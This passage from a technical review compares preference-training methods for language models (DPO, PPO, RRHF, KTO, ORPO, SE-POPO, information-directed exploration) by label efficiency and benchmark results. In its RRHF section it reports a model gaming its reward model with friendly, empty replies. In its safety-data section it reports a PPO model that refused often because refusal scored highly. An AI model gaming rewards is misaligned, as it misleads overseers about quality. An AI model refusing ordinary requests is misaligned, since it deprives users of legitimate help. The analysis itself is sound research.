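If this explanation is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which made them much easier to generate. Applying the reward model to a policy already trained with DPO raised its win rate by only about 1 point.

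The other task made judging harder by replacing the usual preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it out. The reward model gave no improvement over DPO. A second pass of DPO gave a slight improvement, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

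Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the labelled pairs cover them better, which would also let a method that suffers from poor coverage catch up. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new prompts, so it may have failed to help because its scores were inaccurate.

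One of the earlier tests also fits the explanation poorly. When the labelled pairs came from the SFT model's own answers, two-stage training that started from the SFT model only roughly matched DPO. Judging full-length summaries should have been as easy as before, so two-stage training should have kept some advantage. Swamy and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of answers that GPT-4o had already labelled. But the result suggests that part of the original gap came from the source of the labelled answers.

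The team also repeated the main comparison on smaller and smaller fractions of the human labels, and two-stage training stayed 10 to 12 points ahead. If it wins because it needs fewer labels, its lead should eventually shrink as labels become plentiful. Swamy and colleagues accept this, and infer that 93,000 pairs are still far too few to teach a policy everything about summarising. The steady lead is consistent with their theory, but also with an advantage unrelated to the number of labels.

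### When the reward model is the weak point

The argument for two-stage training assumes that the reward model can learn what people want. In the bounds from Nika and colleagues, a linear reward model that can only approximate the true reward adds a constant error to RLHF, which more labels cannot reduce. Suppose that error is 0.1 and the reward model has 400 features. Leaving out constant factors and the β × K term, the total shortfall is 0.1 + √(400/40,000) = 0.2 with 40,000 labels and 0.15 with 160,000.

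DPO also has an extra error, but it is proportional to β, so a developer can shrink it by lowering β as the dataset grows. Lowering β too quickly would increase the d_P/(βn) term. The policy also has to be flexible enough to benefit, which is the condition in the top-right cell of the misspecification table.

Shi and colleagues also tested this case with GPT-2 Large, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the learned reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better than DPO when it had the true reward and a weak policy, but worse when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was.

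These runs test the effect of limited models and provide little evidence about label efficiency. The team used an online version of DPO and, for answers it had just sampled, gave it exact preference probabilities computed from the true reward. No human dataset could supply these probabilities. They also replaced PPO with a regression loss. Shi and colleagues find a more realistic example in the original DPO work, where DPO beat PPO. They consider the reward model there relatively weak because it also started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes over the data.

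With few labels, a reward model may be weak even if its network is large enough, but the same shortage also weakens DPO's implicit reward. It is not clear from the theory which will be weakened more. A developer can check inexpensively by training both on the same pairs and comparing their accuracy on held-out human labels, preferably for answers from the current policy.

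## Comparisons on the same fixed data

Researchers can't tell from theory which method makes better use of a given set of labels, so they train several methods on the same pairs and compare the results. The papers that introduced RRHF, DPO and KTO all report such comparisons, and later teams ran more careful ones. The original papers usually compare a new method with PPO, which is hard to tune, so the results depend heavily on how well the researchers set up PPO.

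### RRHF against PPO

Yuan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Alpaca models on HH-RLHF. They used one existing reward model, trained on HH-RLHF's human comparisons, to rank the six candidate answers to each prompt for RRHF, to supply PPO's reward, and to score the finished models. PPO and RRHF both raised Alpaca's average score from −1.18 to −1.03, and RRHF with a different way of sampling answers raised it to −0.96.

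The comparison is fair in the sense that both methods were used to raise the same reward model's score, but that score cannot show whether the answers improved. When RRHF sampled new answers during training, the score jumped to 0.34 because the model had learned to write friendly, empty replies.

The human comparison is therefore more informative, but it covered only 100 pairs of answers. Annotators preferred RRHF's answer in 27 pairs and PPO's in 25, and rated the other 48 as ties. The 2-point lead has a standard error of about 7 points, so the result is compatible with a clear lead for either method.

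PPO's settings may also have put it at a disadvantage. The team took them from trlX, an open-source library whose developers had chosen them for a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, and the paper mentions no further tuning for LLaMA or Alpaca.

The most useful result for a developer with few labels comes from training RRHF only on the two answers in each labelled pair. The score was −1.31 whether training started from LLaMA or Alpaca. This was a large improvement for LLaMA, which began at −1.89, but Alpaca got worse. Most of RRHF's gain on Alpaca therefore came from new answers ranked by the reward model. The ranking loss also contributed, since removing it from one version of the full method lowered the score from −1.03 to −1.14.

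### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. For this task, the team tuned PPO by normalising its rewards, adjusting its settings and trying four limits on the KL divergence. DPO still earned more reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores.

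That last result reflects PPO's training more than its use of labels. With the true reward, the exact solution of the shared objective gives the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. If DPO did better than PPO trained on the true reward, the PPO runs cannot have reached that solution.

The second task was summarising forum posts with GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). The team barely tuned DPO's β. They also compared the two methods directly:

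| Judge | Share preferring DPO to PPO |
|---|---|
| People (272 judgements) | 58% |
| GPT-4, asked for a good and concise summary | 54% |
| GPT-4, asked only for a good summary | 47% |

Changing the wording of GPT-4's instructions changed which method won. The result from human judges is about 2.7 standard errors above 50% if the judgements were independent, but it is less certain than that because some pairs had more than one judge. People preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO had improved only modestly on its starting point.

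The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. The team downloaded a PPO model that others had trained on HH-RLHF, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Instead, they compared DPO with a fine-tuned Pythia model by sampling 128 answers to each prompt and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this baseline or better. This shows that DPO can match a compute-heavy use of a reward model, but not that it beats PPO on dialogue.

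### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that KTO matches or exceeds DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They split each preference pair into two separate examples to train KTO on the same data as DPO. Their evidence includes mathematics tests as well as judgements from people and GPT-4.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* includes a baseline called PPO that, unlike the PPO in two-stage RLHF, has no reward model and samples no new answers. It trains on the fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every other answer. This baseline did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama 30B, but the result does not show how KTO or DPO compares with two-stage RLHF.

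In this first set of experiments, preference training of any kind gave almost no improvement over SFT on models up to 7 billion parameters, so a tie between two methods on such a model is weak evidence that they are equally good. The differences between losses became statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

KTO trains on single answers rather than pairs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that it can match DPO even after discarding up to 90% of the good answers. With 10,000 pairs, that would mean training on 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones. A developer who already has many "thumbs down" ratings and few good examples could therefore use KTO even with too few pairs for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the choice of loss should depend on the setting.

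### PPO with better tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that poor tuning explained PPO's weak results in academic papers. They started from a basic version of PPO, normalised the advantages, raised the batch size from 64 to 512, and slowly moved the reference policy towards the current policy instead of keeping it frozen.

| Version | Dialogue: reward-model score | Code: introductory problems solved |
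|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The changes made a large difference on code, where basic PPO did much worse than the model it started from. They made little difference on dialogue, where even basic PPO would have beaten DPO's score of 0.611.

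The dialogue models were versions of Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF, and a reward model not used in their training graded them. RRHF scored 0.523 and PRO 0.529, both slightly below the SFT model. The paper gives no tuning details for either method, though RRHF's poor result is consistent with what Yuan and colleagues found when they used only the labelled pairs.

GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and worse on 30, with 28 ties. People preferred PPO's answers 45% of the time and DPO's 29%. The GPT-4 gap is 1.4 standard errors, and the human gap is about 1.9 if people also judged 100 prompts. Neither result is conclusive alone, but both favor PPO, as do the reward-model scores.

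Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They varied its batch size and tried β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, but kept one learning rate. They did not try β at 0.01, which worked much better for DPO than 0.1 in *LSC-DPO*. Lambert recalls that early users of DPO also struggled to find settings that worked, so a weak DPO baseline is as plausible as a weak PPO one. Still, PPO's lead of 0.107 was much larger than the 0.014 by which DPO's score varied across the three values of β.

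#### Safety data

The results on SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately, depend heavily on which pairs the methods used. In the paper's main comparison, PPO's answers were more helpful than DPO's (1.69 against −2.86) and slightly safer (99.5% against 95.8%). But PPO used the full dataset, while DPO used a version without the pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe. Other results in the paper allow fairer comparisons.

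| Training pairs | Method | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | PPO | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| All | DPO | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | PPO | −8.04 | 94.9% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | DPO | −2.86 | 95.8% |

On the full data, with the same starting model, PPO did much better than DPO. On the filtered data DPO did better, although the two runs appear to have started from different SFT models. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model learned only about safety from the filtered pairs. Refusing to answer therefore earned a high score, and the model trained with PPO often refused. PPO makes fuller use of what the reward model has learned, which improves results when the labels cover what people want but worsens them when the labels leave something out.

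#### Code

PPO's largest wins were on programming contest problems with Code Llama 34B. On the hardest problems in the APPS dataset, it solved 9.1% within five attempts, compared with 3.9% for the SFT model and 3.7% for a version of DPO trained on newly sampled programs. On the CodeContest dataset, PPO solved 22.4%, the SFT model 15.2% and ordinary DPO none. The gain depended on model size, and with Code Llama 7B, PPO did slightly worse than SFT on APPS.

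These experiments used no human preferences. Software ran each program against test cases, and PPO received a reward of 10 if the program passed them all. PPO could therefore get nearly perfect feedback on every new program, with no human labelling. DPO's score of zero also looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method, since the trained model was writing meaningless fragments of code. The results are good evidence for reinforcement learning where answers can be checked automatically, but little evidence about how to use 10,000 human labels.

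Code Llama 13B solved an average of 0.24% of APPS coding problems after DPO alone, and 12.8% when SFT came first. With PPO, it solved 13.8% without SFT and 15.1% with it. DPO depended far more than PPO on a starting model that already wrote answers like those in its training pairs.

### Five datasets with one starting model

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more broadly. They started every run from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. For each dataset, they trained the DPO model and PPO's reward model on the same pairs. The PPO runs then used newly generated answers to the prompts from those pairs.

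PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets. On UltraFeedback, PPO scored 62.2 and DPO 61.0. On HH-RLHF, the only one of the five with large-scale human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO scored 57.9 and DPO 57.8. The table shows how many points PPO gained or lost relative to DPO.

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
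| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

If the methods were equally good, PPO would have about a 1 in 32 chance of winning on all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues also report that the average difference is statistically significant. PPO's overall lead therefore seems real but small, and the averages for individual skills can mislead. All of PPO's advantage in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe and PPO reduced its safety by less. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

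PPO's most consistent gain over DPO was in coding, where it was ahead on every dataset, partly because DPO often made the model worse at coding. Across the five datasets, DPO's average coding score was 1.6 points below the SFT model's, while PPO's was 1.3 points above it. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, which may explain their better results on reasoning problems.

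PPO's advantage is much smaller in the study by Ivison and colleagues than in the one by Xu and colleagues. The two studies differ in model, benchmarks and tuning, so it is hard to say why. On HH-RLHF, the one dataset that both used, Xu and colleagues had a reward model and other judges rate the answers, whereas most of the benchmarks used by Ivison and colleagues test specific skills. PPO could easily get better ratings without doing much better on the skill tests. Ivison and colleagues did find a larger advantage for PPO on AlpacaEval 2, averaging 3.4 points.

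### Eight direct methods on equal terms

Comparisons between direct methods have often given each method a different amount of SFT or tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove these differences. They first tested ORPO and ASFT, which combine SFT and preference training in one stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in three ways and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

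| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT first, then the full loss with its SFT term | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT first, then the preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% from the same SFT model, which is well within the error of ORPO's 24.1%, and it did slightly better than ORPO on Arena-Hard. Comparing DPO with one-stage ORPO would have given DPO a lead of almost 9 points, most of it from the separate SFT stage. The second row also shows that adding SFT alone did not improve ORPO, which improved only when the team removed the SFT term from its loss.

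Tuning the β setting that the team had added to both losses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On summaries of forum posts, it raised ASFT's win rate from about 44% to 87%.

In their main experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods starting from the same SFT models. Four of the methods were pointwise: ASFT, APO-Zero, Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and Cal-DPO. They used 73,396 preference pairs for summarisation and 61,135 from UltraFeedback for general instructions. For each method, they tried at least 24 combinations of settings, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. The table gives each method's win rate at its best settings.

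| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B model | Arena-Hard, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
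| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

Seven of the eight methods scored between 90% and 93% on summaries, and only ASFT was clearly worse. The seven differed by at most 2.4 points, less than the roughly 3.5 points needed to tell two methods apart with 500 test prompts. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 3-billion-parameter model, all eight methods had similar scores.

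With the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods averaged 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and the pointwise methods averaged 22.6%. The worst pairwise method beat the best pointwise one by 3.6 points, but the differences among the pairwise methods are too small to rank them.

ORPO and ASFT both score an answer by its odds, so comparing them is the cleanest test of whether the pairwise loss itself raises the win rate. ORPO, which uses a pairwise loss, had a win rate 7.4 points higher than ASFT's. Cal-DPO, which adds two terms to a DPO-style loss to pull each answer's score towards a fixed target, did 3.6 points worse than DPO. Scoring answers by their odds rather than by comparison with a reference policy made no consistent difference.

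These numbers are the same in the first version of the paper, from February 2025, and the final ICML 2026 version, which adds further tests. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. On mathematics problems with 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, pairwise methods matched or beat pointwise ones. The final version also includes a comparison of all 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the division into pairwise and pointwise gives the largest gap, so the grouping is unlikely to be the result of a few lucky runs.

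The evidence has two weaknesses. The team appears to have chosen each method's settings by its test score, which inflates every score, though it benefits all eight methods similarly. GPT-4 models also labelled the UltraFeedback pairs and judged most of the results, so the labeller and the judge may share biases. The mathematics tests reduce this concern because software can check the answers.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses needlessly keep training the model on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. This does little harm on an easy task, and on a very hard one neither pointwise nor pairwise losses work well. Pairwise losses should therefore help most on tasks of medium difficulty. This explanation fits the table, but the team has no independent measure of difficulty that would predict where a new task falls.

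The comparison leaves out KTO and newer losses, such as the one in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, which reports consistent gains on mathematics and human preference data.

### What happens with fewer labels

Most of the results above come from datasets of between 20,000 and 170,000 pairs. A higher score at 60,000 pairs does not show that a method is better at 1,000. Suppose one method's shortfall from the best policy is 0.1 + √(400/n) and another's is √(1,600/n), where n is the number of pairs. The first method has less to learn, but its error of 0.1 remains however many pairs it is given. The shortfalls are equal at 40,000 pairs. With 60,000 pairs, the second method is slightly better (0.16 against 0.18), but with 1,000, the first is much better (0.73 against 1.26).

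To detect such a crossing, researchers would have to train each method on a series of random subsets of the same data. Xu, Ivison, Gorbatovski and their colleagues did not do this in their main comparisons, but two of the comparisons contain partial evidence.

Xu and colleagues also trained both methods on only the "helpful-base" part of HH-RLHF. PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602, and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544, close to the SFT model's 0.532. PPO kept 38% of its improvement over SFT and DPO kept 14%. This favours PPO when there is less data, but the smaller set also had no harmlessness comparisons, so the drops reflect the loss of that type of comparison as well as having fewer comparisons overall.

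Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three datasets cut to 60,908 pairs, and also ran DPO on the full datasets. Together, the results give a rough estimate of how many more pairs DPO would need to match PPO.

| Dataset | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, more pairs | Pairs in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 158,530 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 180,099 |
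| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 500,000 |

In each case, DPO with the larger set did better than PPO with the smaller one. If DPO's score rises by the same amount each time the data doubles, DPO would need about 1.4 times as many pairs to match PPO on HH-RLHF, 1.5 times on Nectar and 3.1 times on StackExchange. These ratios are very uncertain because they depend on differences of 0.1 to 1.1 points, and ordinary variation between runs could be half a point. They also apply above 60,000 pairs, where DPO was already improving slowly.

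Swamy and colleagues varied the number of labels, but they used the DPO loss in both arms, so they did not test PPO itself. Shi and colleagues used as few as 1,000 pairs, but measured only how well each method ranked existing answers.

Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data instead, from 2,079 to 207,865 conversations, while keeping the preference pairs fixed. With about 20,000 conversations, every method reached at least 95% of its final win rate. With 2,000 to 10,000, the order of the methods changed, and DPO and IPO, which both use a reference policy, did best. At 6,236 conversations, even ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO. A small team with few example answers and few preference labels therefore has some reason to prefer DPO or IPO, but the experiment did not test fewer preference pairs.

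### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF matches PPO | 100 human comparisons and scores from the reward model used in training, with borrowed PPO settings (Yuan and colleagues) | Weak |
| DPO beats PPO | People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, but there was no working PPO baseline on dialogue (Rafailov and colleagues) | Weak, and later comparisons favour PPO |
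| KTO matches DPO | Same data and several model sizes, but preference training barely helped the smaller models (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | Moderate |
| DPO beats RRHF and PRO | One dialogue dataset, with no tuning details for RRHF or PRO (Xu and colleagues) | Weak to moderate |
| PPO beats DPO on general tasks | A lead on all five datasets, averaging 0.7 points (Ivison and colleagues), and a larger lead on dialogue (Xu and colleagues) | Moderate for a small advantage |
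| PPO beats DPO on code with automatic tests | Large gains on 34-billion-parameter models, but one DPO run apparently failed (Xu and colleagues) | Moderate, and not evidence about human labels |
| DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO perform about equally after tuning | At least 24 combinations of settings per method (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Fairly strong at about 60,000 pairs |
| Pairwise losses beat pointwise ones | Clear separation on Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, but not on easier tasks or a smaller model (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Fairly strong for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
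| PPO needs fewer human labels than DPO | One smaller, less varied subset (Xu and colleagues) and rough estimates above 60,000 pairs (Ivison and colleagues) | Weak, especially below 10,000 pairs |

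## Collecting comparisons during training and choosing which pairs to label

In the comparisons so far, every method used the same fixed set of labels. A developer who has not yet spent the labelling budget can instead collect labels in rounds, deciding in each round which answers people should compare.

The word "online" has two meanings in this research. In much of the research, it means that the policy generates new answers during training and a model fitted to the existing labels evaluates them, which takes more computation but no more human labels. Elsewhere, it means that people, or a simulator standing in for them, label the new answers during training.

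### Coverage as a ratio

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by how much more often a policy gives an answer than the model that wrote the labelled answers. In their analysis that model is the reference policy:

coverage ratio = largest value of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

If the ratio is 100, the policy gives some answer 100 times as often as the reference policy does, so a mistake in that answer's learned reward can matter 100 times as much as it did in the data. Leaving out constants, the shortfalls from the best policy are at most:

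DPO: C_global × √ε

two-stage RLHF: C_local × √ε

Here ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers. C_global is the largest ratio any policy could have, and C_local is the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. C_local is never larger than C_global and may be much smaller. It can still be large, because KL divergence is an average, and a policy with a modest average can have an extreme ratio on a rare answer.

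RLHF has the smaller constant because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. As long as the reward model's scores are bounded, this keeps the trained policy within a fixed divergence of the reference. DPO has no such guarantee. Suppose the reference policy gives only answers A and B, and DPO learns the right ratio of A to B but makes both 10% less likely than they should be. The loss does not change, and the missing 10% goes to a third answer, C, which the reference never gives. In RLHF, such a policy would produce C in about one sample in ten and incur an enormous penalty each time.

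Moving probability to unlabelled answers sometimes improves the policy. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best answer, C, is missing from the data and B's features lie halfway between those of A and C. If the policy starts with a probability of one third for each answer and learns from the labels to make B 2.7 times as likely as A, the shared features also make C 2.7 times as likely as B. The probabilities of A, B and C become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both labelled answers lose probability, but the policy is better because the best answer is now the most likely. This is one reason the fall in both probabilities during DPO training is hard to interpret.

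Song and colleagues also tested a partial remedy called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled samples from the policy. On forum-post summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, averaged over three seeds, and the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose by 4.3 points, about two standard errors given the spread between seeds. HyPO did worse than published PPO results on this task, but it needed no reward model and no extra labels.

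### Rival explanations for the online advantage

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked why online training, which uses new answers, works better than offline training even when both start from the same labels. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human annotators to relabel four public datasets. Offline training applied the IPO loss to those pairs. Online training fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, used it to judge new answers from the policy, and applied the same loss to the results.

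Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning does not explain the gap, because the team tried several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs. They then tested five other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
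| Online data covers more kinds of answers | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The labelled answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the final online policy | Barely better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking answers | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | The preference model ranked answers best, but policies that ranked better did not write better |
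| The loss contrasts two answers | Train only on the winning answers | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative because it changes only when the policy trains on each pair. Without shuffling, offline training on the saved data repeats the online run step for step. Only heavy shuffling did harm, so a pair seems to help most while the policy is still close to the version that generated it.

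Coverage may still explain part of the gap. The shuffled data worked about as well as online training when policies learned only from winning answers. With larger policies, the shuffled data also closed much of the gap on two of three tasks. The main experiments used T5 policies with 770 million parameters, so coverage may explain more of the gap in today's larger models.

In the second test, offline training worked best when the SFT model had written at least one answer in each pair, which is useful to know if only one round of labelling is possible. Better answers did not make better training data if they were unlike anything the starting policy would write.

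### Why a weak opponent wastes labels

The number of labels needed also depends on what the new answers are compared with. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 10 and answer B a true reward of 9, and annotators compare each with a poor answer whose reward is 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 99.995% of the time and B wins 99.988%. Separating these win rates by two standard errors takes about 110,000 comparisons for each answer. If annotators compare A with B directly, A wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to show that it is better.

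*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds this effect in the guarantees for every earlier online method. The proofs divide by p × (1 − p), the information per label from the earlier table, to convert an error in predicted preference into an error in reward. For lopsided pairs, p × (1 − p) shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra point of reward difference, so the number of labels needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with R_max, the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. Researchers had suspected that this growth might be unavoidable.

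Their method, SE-POPO, avoids it by replacing the opponent from time to time:

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. For each prompt, take one answer from the policy in training and one from the opponent, and have the pair labelled.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for the probability, according to its own implicit reward, that it beats the opponent.
4. After a set number of labels, make the trained policy the new opponent and start again from the reference policy.

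In each interval, the policy only has to become moderately better than the current opponent, rather than find the best answer in one go, and it takes few labels to show that improvement. Reward rises by at least a constant amount in each interval, so the number of intervals needed grows in proportion to R_max. When the labels fit several reward functions about equally well, the bonus encourages exploration by favouring one under which the policy would win more often.

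Leaving out log factors, the number of labels SE-POPO needs is at most proportional to:

d × R_max^7 / (allowed shortfall)²

This result settles a question about growth but doesn't help in planning a budget. With R_max at 10, R_max^7 is 10 million, while e^10 is about 22,000. If the older bounds grew as e^R_max and the constants were equal, the new bound would be larger until R_max reached about 21, a reward gap at which the worse answer would win roughly once in a billion comparisons.

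Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds and compared SE-POPO with two other online methods, iterative DPO and XPO, which adds a reward-based exploration bonus. They used a simplified version of SE-POPO's bonus because sampling new answers for the full version was too slow.

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
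|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4 | 91.3 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 91.8 | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 92.4 | 40.1 |

The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results in the first two columns, where SE-POPO leads DPO by about one point. SE-POPO's 4-point lead in the last column is less than two standard errors, counting only the error from the choice of prompts.

In a side experiment, the team ran iterative DPO with both answers from the current policy, then again with one answer from the starting model. After three rounds, the win rates against the starting model were 91.2% and 89.4%, respectively. In the second setup, the distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds. The policy was already beating the starting model nearly every time, so the labels added little information.

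### Google DeepMind's four procedures

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. The experiments fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, already trained with SFT, on 200,000 prompts ranging from creative writing to mathematics. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the annotators. It scored both answers and drew the label at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability.

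| Procedure | Answers compared | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the SFT model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the latest policy | Retrain both models every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | A random two of 16 from the current policy | Adjust both models after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The most informative two of 16 from the current policy | Adjust both models after every 64 labels |

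All four fit a reward model and then train the policy on its outputs. The team also tried online training without a reward model, but the best result was only somewhat better than offline RLHF and much worse than the online version with a reward model.

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE. For a pair of answers Y and Y′, the reward model estimates the probability that Y would win, and the update changes the log-probability of Y in proportion to:

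P(Y beats Y′) − 0.5 + ε

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights. The update uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of being preferred to Y′ and ε is zero, Y gets a signal of +0.3 and Y′ gets −0.3.

The team calls the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the signals in the example become +0.35 and −0.25. The gap between them is the same, but the pair as a whole now gains probability. The paper does not explain why this works. A plausible reason is that without the nudge, pushing answers down can move probability to text the policy has never sampled, as can happen in DPO.

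Much of the computation goes into answers that nobody labels. After each batch of 64 labels, the policy update also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the labelled prompts, then pairs from 64 new prompts. With 16 answers sampled per prompt, this comes to 32 answers for every label.

### Choosing the pair the ensemble disagrees about

Information-directed exploration requires an estimate of how uncertain the reward model is about different answers. Asghari and colleagues estimated this by attaching 100 extra scoring networks to the reward model's main body. Each network has a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns from the labels. The fixed parts make the networks' initial scores differ, and training brings the scores into agreement on the kinds of answers that the labels cover. The extra networks add well under 5% to the parameter count.

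Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every one of the 100 networks predicts the probability that the first answer wins, and the procedure sends the pair with the highest variance among those predictions for labelling. If half the networks predict 0.9 for one pair and the other half predict 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 0.5 for another pair, the average is the same but the variance is 0. A label on the first pair will show which half is right, while a label on the second would add almost no information because all the networks already predict a toss-up.

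One of the paper's example prompts asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

Asghari and colleagues found that information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. They measured win rates against the SFT model on 1,000 prompts not used in training or tuning. According to them, earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, so a tenfold reduction would be a substantial advance.

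The saving comes from several changes together: new answers, frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Comparing online RLHF on random pairs with information-directed exploration would isolate most of the effect of choosing pairs, but the paper only plots the two curves and doesn't give a number for the difference. Periodic RLHF adds no useful comparison at 20,000 labels, because it is the same as offline RLHF until its first update, which comes after 25,600 labels.

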